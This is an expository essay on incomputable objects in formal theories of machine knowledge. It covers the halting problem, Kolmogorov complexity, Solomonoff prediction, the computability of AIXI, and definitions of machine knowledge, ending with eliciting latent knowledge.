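# Incomputable Objects in Formal Theories of Machine Knowledge

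## Computable, incomputable and too expensive to compute

Formal theories of machine knowledge try to state exactly what a machine knows, or what an ideal knower would predict from the same evidence. Several of them rely on mathematical objects that no program can compute. The best-known is the predictor Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which averages the predictions of all programs and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No program can compute its predictions, although they converge to the right ones on every sequence that a program could generate.

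The value of such a theorem is unclear, because it guarantees that an ideal knower does well but nobody can run the ideal knower. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, asks "what have we gained?" and finds the gains small. Other researchers regard the ideal as a standard that real systems can approach. Before taking a side, it helps to separate the several situations that "no program can compute it" covers, because some are much worse than others for a person who wants to use the theorem.

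### Programs and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step. Alan Turing made this idea precise in 1936 with an imagined machine that has finitely many internal states, an endless tape divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Each table can be written as a string of symbols, so all the machines fit into one numbered list, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on.

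Turing then described a universal machine, which can run every program. Given the number i of a machine and an input w, it does what that machine would do with w, so U(i, w) = Mᵢ(w). An ordinary computer is a universal machine apart from its limited memory. Church, Gödel, Kleene and Post defined computation in other ways, but all the definitions turned out to give the same computable functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computability and Complexity*). A proof that no Turing machine can do something therefore applies to programs in every programming language.

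Some programs never stop, often because of a simple loop that a compiler could catch. The encyclopedia gives a harder example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether such a program would halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it would not.

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. Turing proved that no program can do this. Suppose a program H could. Then a programmer could write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore halts if H predicts that it will run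 forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will halt. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

The proof shows that no single program is right about every case, but many programs are right about many cases, and compilers and model checkers do analyse most of the code that people write. A function is incomputable when no program halts with the right answer for every input, however much time and memory it has. The term applies only to infinite families of questions. A single yes-or-no question is always computable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

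An intractable problem, by contrast, can be solved by a program that always halts with the right answer, but the program needs more time or memory than anyone has. One example is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. For a list of a hundred large numbers, a program can try every selection, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years. Better methods reduce the work, but every known one still takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Faster hardware helps a little. Accepting an approximate answer also helps, because matching the target to a fixed number of digits is easy and the user knows how large the error can be. Neither remedy works in general for an incomputable function, because no amount of hardware is enough to compute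 it and the approximations that exist often have no known bound on their error.

### Levels of incomputability

To find how many of the first thousand machines on Turing's list eventually halt when started on a blank tape, a program can run all thousand side by side and add one to a counter whenever a machine stops. The counter never goes down, and after some finite time it shows the right number. But nothing in the run shows when the count is final, because a machine that is still running might stop later or might never stop.

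The function that counts how many of the first n machines eventually halt is semi-computable, meaning that a program can approach its value only from below, with estimates that never get worse but no way to determine how close they are. The function is also incomputable. A program that could compute the exact count for every n could run the first n machines until that many had stopped, conclude that the rest never will, and so solve the halting problem.

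When the program guesses whether the number of halting machines is odd, its guess flips each time another machine stops, so a right guess may turn wrong before it turns right again. After the last halt, the guess stops changing. A function is limit-computable if some program's successive guesses converge to its values, even if a later guess is sometimes worse than an earlier one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can interrupt at any point for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but the user does not know how long that is. The Solomonoff predictor is limit-computable because each of its predictions is a ratio of two semi-computable quantities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both improve.

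Some functions cannot be computed even by this kind of guessing. To describe them, logicians use an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. Turing introduced oracle machines in 1939. A machine with a halting oracle can compute the count of halting machines directly, by asking about each machine in turn. But the argument about D applies unchanged to programs that may use the oracle, so these programs have their own halting problem, which the oracle does not solve.

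The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* discusses a more natural example, the problem of deciding whether a given program halts on every input. With a halting oracle, one can test the inputs one at a time, and if the program fails to halt on some input, the test will eventually find it. If the program halts on all of them, the test goes on forever. No other method that uses the oracle can decide the problem for every program either.

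The arithmetical hierarchy sorts such problems into levels. "This program halts" has the form "there is a number of steps t after which the program has stopped", and "this program halts on every input" has the form "for every input there is a number of steps t after which the program has stopped". Whether a program has stopped after t steps can be checked mechanically, and the level of the problem depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of that check. Each further alternation raises the problem one level, and a machine needs an oracle for the level below to list the cases where the answer is yes.

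Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent would be useless as a guide to practical research if it were above the limit-computable level of the hierarchy, which is the highest level an ordinary machine can approach. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, chooses actions by planning with a Solomonoff-style predictor, and it fails this test. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected value, and no sequence of improving estimates can be relied on to reveal the tie. Leike and Hutter get a limit-computable agent by changing the definition of long-run value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Limit computability seems a sensible minimum requirement for an ideal, but an engineer with a limit-computable ideal still has no way to tell when an approximation has become good.

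### Kolmogorov complexity

The most common incomputable quantity in these theories is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a fixed universal machine. A string with a pattern has a short program. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the classic example of 01 repeated n times, whose description grows only by about log₂ n bits. A million repetitions make a string of two million bits, but a program can print it using a short loop and about twenty bits to encode the number one million. A string from two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

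The complexity of strings has no upper bound. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that only 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 binary programs have length n or less. Each outputs at most one string, and there are infinitely many strings, so for any n some string has complexity above n.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, because that choice fixes which programs count as short. The invariance theorem limits this dependence for machines of a suitable kind, which Vitányi (2020) calls optimal in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*. One such machine can run a translator for another's programs, so the two complexities of any string differ by at most the length of a translator, which is a constant. The theorem does not hold for every universal machine. A machine that accepts only programs typed out twice in a row is still universal, but it doubles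 every complexity. Sterkenburg adds that the constant is harmless only if one fixes the two machines first and then looks at longer and longer strings. For a given string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a program of 10,000 bits computes the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A programmer can wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings, shortest first, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above 1,000,000 bits. The number 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits to write, and on a convenient machine the loop might take another 80, so the search program is about 10,100 bits long. It will stop, because strings of such high complexity exist. A program of about 10,100 bits has then printed a string that no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction, so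 the complexity program cannot exist.

A longer complexity program would lead to the same contradiction. If it took five million bits, the programmer would set the threshold at a billion, and the larger number would take only about ten extra bits to write. The threshold can always grow much faster than the program that contains it. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase of fifty-seven letters. Vitányi's version of the proof gives the stronger result that any program that answers for infinitely many strings must get at least one wrong, even if it gives no answer for most strings.

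Kolmogorov complexity is still semi-computable from above, meaning that an algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge to the true value. A program can contain a string x in full and print it, so the complexity of x is at most the length of x plus a constant. Starting from this bound, the algorithm runs all programs up to that length in parallel, one step at a time. Whenever a program shorter than the current estimate halts with output x, the algorithm lowers the estimate to that program's length. The estimate never rises, and it reaches the true complexity after finitely many steps.

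The estimate remains uncertain because some shorter programs are still running, and any of them might yet print x. A halting oracle would remove this uncertainty, since one could discard the programs that never halt and wait for the rest to finish; *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) makes the same point. Without an oracle, no program can produce lower estimates that rise to the true value, because one could then compute that value by waiting until the lower and upper estimates met. Stopping after a fixed number of steps does not work either, since Vitányi shows that for any number of steps and any size of error, the estimate is still off by more than the chosen error for infinitely many strings.

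Having a string can be little help in finding its complexity. The complexity of a million-bit string is a number that takes about twenty bits to write. Vitányi reports that Bauwens and Shen proved that at every length there are strings for which a person who has the string would still need, as extra information, all but a constant number of the bits it takes to write the complexity.

### Where an incomputable object stands in a result

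An incomputable object can appear in different places in a theorem, and where it appears matters at least as much as its level of incomputability. Kolmogorov complexity can appear in any of these places, as the example of file compression shows.

A method that compresses each file by finding the shortest program that outputs it includes an incomputable step, so nobody can run it as stated. The Solomonoff predictor has the same problem, because each prediction requires a sum over all programs. Stopping the search after an hour gives a different method, which needs its own theorem.

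Suppose the maker of an ordinary file compressor defines success as coming within five per cent of a file's Kolmogorov complexity. The software runs, but in general nobody can check that it has succeeded. Failure is easier to establish, since a sufficiently shorter program for the same file would prove it. Vitányi writes that when we estimate complexity with a real compressor, "we never know how close we are to it." A standard compressor would treat a file holding the first billion binary digits of π as random, though a short program prints it. In his work with Cilibrasi, Vitányi assumed that natural data contain no such hidden mathematics and that a good compressor finds most of the patterns there are. This is plausible for many kinds of data, but the software cannot confirm it. Bloem and colleagues, in work that Vitányi cites, replaced this assumption with the formal condition that the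 data come from a specified class of models. Under that condition, a computable function approximates the complexity, and the probability of an error larger than k bits falls exponentially with k.

The incomputable object may also appear only in a bound on a computable method, and then it may not prevent anyone from running the method or checking the result. Vitányi reports an algorithm that takes a string x and produces a list of candidate programs, in time that grows only as a power of the length of x. The list is guaranteed to include a program within a constant number of bits of the shortest program for x. The length of the shortest program is incomputable, but the proof covers every x, so the guarantee holds without anyone having to find that length. Since the shortest program is no longer than any program that anyone will ever discover for x, some entry in the list is at most a constant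 number of bits longer than any future discovery, though the algorithm does not show which entry that is.

Constants of this kind can still make a bound useless. One popular method estimates the complexity of very short strings by running many small Turing machines and counting how often they output each string, since strings with short programs are produced more often. The theorem behind the method relates complexity to output frequency only up to a constant. Vitányi objects that this constant is probably well over 100 bits, while the complexities reported from the experiments are below about 20 bits.

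## Knowledge as ideal prediction

The Solomonoff predictor rests on the idea that to know the world is to predict one's observations. A mechanic who knows that an engine's coolant pump leaks can predict that the temperature gauge will climb. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend this idea by arguing that people model past data to decide what to do next, and that for this purpose "only the predictions and not the models themselves" matter. They also argue that one can rewrite classification, regression and other learning problems as predicting the next item in a sequence.

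The theory therefore deals with a single task, predicting observations that arrive as a sequence of bits. Before each bit arrives, the predictor gives a probability that it will be 1. The higher the probabilities it gives to the bits that actually arrive, the more it knows about their source.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained several predictors for this task. According to Sterkenburg, one was a weighted average over all computable probability distributions, and Solomonoff noted that no program could compute it. His presentation was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the precise framework around 1970, and the modern definition follows Levin's version.

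### Building the predictor

The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine that reads its input and prints its output one bit at a time, and cannot erase a bit it has printed. A program may print forever, so it can serve as a hypothesis about an endless sequence of observations.

To weight the programs, imagine that someone feeds the machine random input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of 10 bits turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and a particular program of 20 bits with probability 2⁻²⁰. Each program's weight is 2 to the minus its length. The probability of a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

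M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only programs that would not print x without their last bit, so that a program isn't counted again when useless bits are added to its end. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose that only three programs existed. A program of 2 bits prints 1 forever, a program of 3 bits prints 101010 and so on, and a program of 4 bits repeats 110. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The predictor learns only by dropping programs whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far and rescaling the weights of the rest. All three programs print 1 first. The programs that print 1 next have a total weight of 5/16 out of 7/16, so the predictor gives a second 1 a probability of 5/7. If the second bit is 1, the alternating program is dropped, and the probability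 of a third 1 is 4/5. If the third bit is 0, only the program that repeats 110 is left, and the predictor uses its output for every later prediction.

Hypotheses that involve chance fit into the same scheme. Consider a program that starts with 20 bits of instructions to copy the rest of the input to the output. Since the rest of the input is coin tosses, so is the output, and the program amounts to the hypothesis that the observations are random, with weight 2⁻²⁰. Other programs turn the coin tosses into a biased coin or a statistical model of the weather. One can therefore also write the predictor as a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on:

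M(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

In the mixture form, each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the latest bit, and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. An unlikely bit therefore doesn't eliminate a hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter set the initial weight of a hypothesis at 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, and report that the mixture agrees with the coin-tossing definition up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg gives a more general theorem, that varying the universal machine in the coin-tossing definition produces exactly the same class of predictors as varying the weights in the mixture.

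### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. Suppose we add one to the three programs above, also 4 bits long, that prints 11 and then nothing more. It contributes 1/16 to M(11) but nothing to M(110) or M(111). After observing 11, the predictor now assigns probability 2/3 to a 1 and 1/6 to a 0, and leaves the remaining 1/6 unassigned.

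A semi-measure is a function in which the probabilities of the possible next bits may add up to less than one, but never to more. Some researchers have read the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if a binary sequence can encode anything, it could also encode the end of the world. He regards semi-measures mainly as a formal device, used because a program can easily list all the machines, including those that stop producing output, but no program can list all and only the hypotheses whose probabilities add up to one.

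Deleting the silent programs makes the mixture harder to compute, because it requires knowing which programs keep printing forever, and this is as hard as knowing which programs halt on every input. Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that for at least one universal machine the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable. Solomonoff proposed a repair that is easier to compute, which keeps the silent programs and rescales the two probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. The rescaled predictor is limit-computable and predicts at least as well as the original.

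### The regret bound

The standard measure of a predictor's error is log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that arrived, its loss on that bit is −log₂ p. The loss is zero when p is 1, one bit when p is 1/2 and two bits when p is 1/4. The total loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its bits. The regret of one predictor relative to another is its total loss minus the other's on the same sequence.

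The main theorem states that on every sequence and at every time, the mixture's regret relative to any of its hypotheses μᵢ is at most −log₂ wᵢ. The proof has three steps.

The probability that a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to successive bits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the mixture's total loss on x is −log₂ M(x) and the hypothesis's is −log₂ μᵢ(x).

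All terms in the mixture are zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The left side is the mixture's loss, and the right side is the hypothesis's loss plus a constant that does not depend on x or its length.

If a hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture can lose at most 100 bits more than that hypothesis over all time. If the hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and is always right, its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total, even over a billion observations. The mixture loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability below one half, so this happens fewer than 100 times. If the hypothesis instead gives one value of each bit a probability of 90 per cent and is right nine times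 in ten, it loses about 469,000 bits on a million observations, and the mixture loses at most 100 bits more.

The theorem does not require the hypothesis to be true or the data to come from any probability distribution, but it does not limit when the extra loss occurs. A source might produce one simple pattern for a million steps and then switch to another, and the mixture may incur extra loss at the switch. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a bound on the remaining errors that depends on how complex the true source is given the past data, so few errors remain if the past resembles the future.

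The size of the constant also matters. A good model of a complicated source might need a program of a million bits (125 kilobytes). A predictor that always assigns probability one half loses exactly one bit per observation, so for the first million observations the bound on the mixture's loss is no lower than this predictor's loss.

If the observations come from a computable probability distribution, the predictor also converges to the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared differences between its predictions and the true probabilities have a finite expected sum over all time, so the differences must shrink to zero. The bound on this sum is proportional to the distribution's Kolmogorov complexity. Leike and Hutter cite a related result that if a predictor that knows the true distribution makes E mistakes, the number of extra mistakes the Solomonoff predictor makes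 grows no faster than the square root of E.

On a sequence of only 1s, the predicted probability of a 0 converges to zero, but not steadily. After n ones it is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n, so it is higher after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this odd behavior on the grounds that simple numbers are more likely to mark a real change, and that both probabilities are tiny.

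They also see the predictor as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, because it gives short programs most of the weight. Sterkenburg replies that the guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis some positive weight, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. The proof above supports him, since it never uses program length. The bound is tighter for short programs only because they started with larger weights. With infinitely many hypotheses, the weights must shrink towards zero in some order, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one order to another.

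### AIXI

The predictor only watches. An agent also acts, and its actions affect what it observes later. Hutter's AIXI extends the mixture to this case. At each step t the agent chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an environment, a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts, possibly with some randomness. If h is the history of all actions and percepts so far, AIXI chooses the action a that maximises

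the sum over all percepts e of ξ(e | h, a) × [γₜr + V(h, a, e)].

The symbol ξ denotes a mixture over all semi-computable environments that gives larger weights to environments of lower Kolmogorov complexity. The mixture assigns probability ξ(e | h, a) to percept e if the agent takes action a after history h. AIXI learns only by conditioning this mixture on the history, which reduces the influence of environments that predicted the history badly.

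The reward r is weighted by γₜ, the discount for step t. The discounts add up to a finite number, so an endless future has a finite value. V(h, a, e) is the expected discounted reward from the next step onwards if the agent keeps choosing the best actions. To calculate it, one applies the same formula to the longer history, and then to every history that could follow. The calculation alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over percepts, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's, except that the environment's replies are averaged rather than assumed to be hostile. With two actions and four percepts, looking ten steps ahead means considering about a billion branches.

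AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. Leike and Hutter report that AIXI explores too little to overcome a bad set of initial weights, so its rewards do not always approach the best available. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed agents that seek information instead of reward. One of these learns to predict the results even of actions it never takes, at least when the environment is deterministic and computable.

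### Where incomputability enters

The regret bound holds even for computable mixtures. For example, a mixture of a thousand computable weather forecasters with equal weights is computable, and its regret relative to the best of them is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The mixture becomes incomputable when it includes every program.

One can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ finishes printing x. The estimates rise towards M(x), so M is semi-computable. But like Kolmogorov complexity, it is not computable.

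A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates. In the example with three programs, suppose that so far only the 2-bit program has printed anything, and it has printed 111. The estimates of M(111) and M(11) are both 1/4, so the predicted probability of a third 1 is 1. When the 4-bit program prints 11, the estimate of M(11) rises to 5/16 and the prediction falls to 4/5. In the full mixture, another program might later print 111 and raise the prediction again.

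Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, first proved that no method can approach the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg found a shorter proof. Suppose there were such a method. Someone could write 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passed one half, then write a 0, and repeat. Each wait ends, because the predictor converges on any sequence that consists of 1s from some point on. This procedure is a program, so the predictor must also converge on the sequence it produces. But the sequence contains infinitely many 0s, and the predictor gives each of them a probability below one half, which is a contradiction. The predictions are therefore limit-computable but not semi-computable. The proof is related to Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.

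AIXI is incomputable, like its mixture, whichever universal machine is used to define it. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that a program could compute AIXI's actions. A second program could then serve as an environment that runs the first, gives reward 0 while AIXI's actions match the first program's output, and gives reward 1 forever after the first mismatch. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. As AIXI keeps following the first program and receiving no reward, the reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero, while the reward it expects from deviating is always at least w. AIXI must therefore deviate at some point, which contradicts the assumption that the first program computes its actions.

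Choosing the best action can be even harder, including for an agent that knows its environment. Suppose the agent has two actions. The first gives reward 1 forever. After the second, the environment picks a number i at random, runs a certain program on input i, and gives reward 1 forever if the program halts. If the program does not halt, the agent receives no further percepts or rewards. The second action is exactly as good as the first if the program halts on every input, and worse otherwise. An optimal agent that breaks ties in favor of the second action therefore takes it exactly when the program halts on every input, which even a halting oracle cannot decide in general. Leike and Hutter use an environment of this kind to show that an optimal agent for a known environment need not be limit-computable.

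AIXI's computability depends on how one defines long-run value. Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end. An agent using this definition prefers an action that gives a tiny reward and lets the world continue forever to one that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world. Under this definition, AIXI is not limit-computable for at least one choice of mixture, even if it only has to come close to the best value, because it is too hard to determine whether a future never ends. Under the recursive definition given above, which counts every reward the agent receives, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is limit-computable for a machine with a halting oracle, but they do not prove that the oracle is necessary.

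Allowing a small margin ε, such as 0.01, removes the problem of ties. After every history, the agent's expected value over its whole future must be within ε of the best possible. Under the recursive definition, estimates of each action's value converge, so some agent that meets this standard is limit-computable. The margin can also shrink towards zero over time at a computable rate.

| What one wants to compute | Level |
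|---|---|
| Probability of a whole sequence, M(x) | Semi-computable, not computable |
| Probability of the next bit, M(x1)/M(x) | Limit-computable, not semi-computable |
| AIXI with the original definition of value | Not limit-computable for at least one mixture, with or without a margin |
| AIXI with the recursive definition | Incomputable; limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| AIXI with the recursive definition, within a margin ε | Limit-computable |
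| Best agent for a known computable environment that never ends, within a margin ε | Computable, if the discounts are |

The last row shows that AIXI is incomputable because of its mixture over all environments, not because of planning. Planning over a long future takes an enormous amount of computation, but if the environment is known and computable, a program can do it to any chosen accuracy. For some choices of universal machine, computing AIXI's actions requires solving the halting problem, even when a margin of error is allowed. Hutter's computable variant, AIXI-tl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

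Leike and Hutter also address AIXI's lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore had designed an agent that seeks information whenever its expected information gain is high enough and otherwise acts like AIXI. Its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, provided the discounting does not make its planning horizon too long. Leike and Hutter replaced both the information-seeking part and the AIXI part with approximations whose error shrinks over time, and obtained a limit-computable agent with the same guarantee.

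### Predictions and facts

These results all concern how well a machine predicts, and some facts are themselves predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the statement that no non-black raven will ever be observed. If the data come from a computable distribution under which this statement is true, the predictor's probability for it converges to one, and in that sense the predictor comes to know it.

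Other facts are harder to find in the predictor. Suppose two programs print the same planetary positions for every night, one by computing orbits around the sun and the other by using epicycles in an earth-centred model. Every observation fits both programs equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The predictor adds their weights, and its forecasts are perfect whichever program has more weight.

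The definition uses only the lengths and outputs of programs. It has no rule for deciding which part of a program's memory stands for the earth, so it gives no basis for interpreting the shorter program's larger weight as a belief about whether the earth moves. Similarly, a program that correctly forecasts the temperature gauge might simulate the coolant pump's leak, or it might use a pattern in the readings that involves no pump. The regret bound is the same for both programs if their lengths are equal.

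## Definitions of what a particular machine knows

A program can predict a temperature gauge's readings perfectly without containing anything that represents a leaking pump. To say that a particular machine knows the pump leaks, one needs a definition that links the machine's state to that fact.

### Mutual information

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. He does not assume that the region contains an agent, a computer or a belief, so the definition may refer only to physical states. One candidate he examines is mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. For a region R and the rest of the system E, it is

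I(R; E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R, E).

H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions one needs on average to identify a state. H(R, E) is the entropy of R and E together. If R and E are independent, H(R, E) equals H(R) + H(E), and the mutual information is zero.

Flint imagines a shipping container in which a computer uses a camera to find an object and stores its position in memory. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Before the scan, the memory is the same wherever the object is, so it carries no information about the position. After the scan, the memory can be used to answer the three yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one place from eight, so the mutual information between memory and position has risen by three bits. A researcher can measure this rise without knowing how the computer encodes positions. But because mutual information depends on a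 probability distribution over states, the researcher has to repeat the experiment many times with the object in different places.

But light from the object also falls on the computer's case. Some photons excite an electron or break a chemical bond there, and over time they leave an imprint from which one could in principle work out where the object is. The case may then have as much information about the position as the memory does, but nobody would say it knows where the object is. The imprint reveals less if the light also depends on many other things that vary from run to run, but the case doesn't use whatever information remains.

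Flint's other counterexample is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer is learning about itself, but the mutual information between a thing and itself always equals its entropy, so it does not rise as the diagram improves. By this measure, a rock has perfect knowledge of itself. One could instead measure the mutual information between the processor and the part of memory that holds the diagram, which would rise. But then someone has to choose the right part of memory, and Flint wanted a test that doesn't require that choice.

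He concludes that knowledge requires information that is useful and accessible. In the same series, he rejects definitions based on physical resemblance, on information shared between coarse and fine descriptions of a system, and on whether the information leads to action.

A program can compute mutual information exactly if there are finitely many states and their probabilities are known. The distribution is an idealisation, because a container has far more microscopic states than any number of trials could sample. Mutual information also ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. Suppose a sheet of paper in the container shows two random 300-digit prime numbers, and the computer's memory holds only their product. The product determines the primes, so the memory has full information about them, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable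 time.

### Algorithmic mutual information

The algorithmic version replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. It uses the conditional complexity K(y | x), the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives x as an extra input. If x is the content of a machine's memory and y is a description of the world, the shared information is

K(y) − K(y | x),

the number of bits that the memory saves in describing the world. Suppose the shortest program for a city's street map is a million bits long, but a program that can read a delivery robot's memory needs only 200,000 bits. The robot then has 800,000 bits of information about the map. This figure concerns one memory and one map, so it requires neither repeated runs nor a probability distribution.

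Each complexity is semi-computable, but their difference, like the ratio in a Solomonoff prediction, is only limit-computable. An estimate of this difference made with a file compressor may therefore be too high or too low.

The definition does not solve the problem of access either, because it sets no limit on how long the shortest program may run. For example, if x is the product of two 300-digit primes and y is the pair of primes, K(y | x) is tiny because a short program can print both primes by trying every possible divisor.

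This definition gives machines almost no credit for mathematical knowledge. A short program can generate the first billion digits of π, so no memory can shorten their description much, and a machine that stores them all scores hardly better than an empty one. The definition might help to compare large bodies of information, but it cannot establish that a machine knows a single fact, such as that the pump leaks. The answer "yes" takes only a few bits, while switching to a different universal machine can change a complexity by hundreds of bits.

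### Outputs that outgrow the description

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) measures a system by what it can produce instead of what it stores. It defines the system's intelligence density as log₂ N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can give to different inputs and C is the length of the program and data that specify it. A system knows a domain, such as multiplication, if N grows without limit as the domain grows while C stays fixed.

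A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is about 700 bits and the density is about 0.01. Extending the table to two-digit numbers multiplies the number of entries by 100 but only doubles log₂ N, so the density falls. The method taught in school works for numbers of any length and needs only the small table and perhaps 100 more bits of rules for carrying, or about 800 bits in all. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6n/800, which grows without limit as n increases.

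The same test rules out Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words. If each reply takes about 1,300 bits, the table needs about 10⁴⁰³ bits, and its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length also fails, even though all its answers are right, because longer numbers require more gates. Choi counts human brains and large language models as knowing their domains, since they produce more and more outputs with a mechanism of fixed size.

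The definition of "independent" uses Kolmogorov complexity. Two outputs are independent if having one barely shortens the shortest program for the other. This rules out pseudo-random number generators, because each output determines the next. Choi describes the incomputable quantity as an "idealized interrogator" that real questioners approach as they become more capable. He also argues that one can often prove how fast N grows without computing any complexities. Most long inputs have no short description, and a program of fixed size cannot supply the missing information, so outputs on unrelated inputs should have little in common.

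This argument also requires the outputs to preserve much of the information in the inputs, because a program that prints 0 for every input also has a fixed size, and its outputs are all the same. Multiplication meets this condition, since anyone who has the product and one factor can recover the other.

A larger problem is that the definition does not require the outputs to be correct. Choi treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the domain, and calls a system with varied but wrong outputs "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". A program that copies its input has a fixed description and as many independent outputs as independent inputs, so it passes the test for knowing multiplication unless one adds a standard of correctness. The definition separates general methods from stored answers, but it applies to whole domains and does not determine which facts a machine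 knows.

### Inference from the whole computation

In work on eliciting latent knowledge, researchers imagine a predictor, a model that forecasts observations such as images from a security camera. They want to train a reporter, a second model that answers questions about what the predictor knows, including things the camera does not show. To judge the reporter's answers, they need to define what counts as the predictor's knowledge.

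The alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes three levels of difficulty. At level 3, the hardest to compute, the predictor knows whatever an ideal observer could infer from its execution trace, the complete record of its computation. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* gives the formal basis for this idea. The observer has a probability distribution P over possible worlds, including the predictor's hardware and everything that happens in it. For any question q that a person might ask, the translation of the trace is

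P(q | trace),

the probability of q given the whole record. Suppose that one number inside the predictor tends to be high when a burglar has replaced a diamond with a photograph. An observer who knows this can read off the theft from the number, however strange the predictor's internal language is.

Demski derived this proposal from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows a truth if they believe it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Demski interprets "would" in terms of probabilities, and he explains why with a row of dominoes. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino and correctly expects the last one to fall. If someone secretly held the last domino in place, the predictor would still expect it to fall. The predictor therefore does not know that the domino will fall if Nozick's conditions cover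 such interventions, whereas on Demski's reading it does know, because the last domino almost always falls given such evidence.

At level 3, however, the predictor also knows things that it has never worked out. Suppose its trace records the positions of ten thousand dominoes in branching, crossing rows, but the predictor has not tried to calculate what happens after a push. The ideal observer can simulate the collisions to find out which dominoes fall. By definition, the predictor then knows this too, even if it would do no better than chance at predicting whether the last domino falls. Demski objects that a reporter built to this standard would know far more than the predictor can realistically be said to know.

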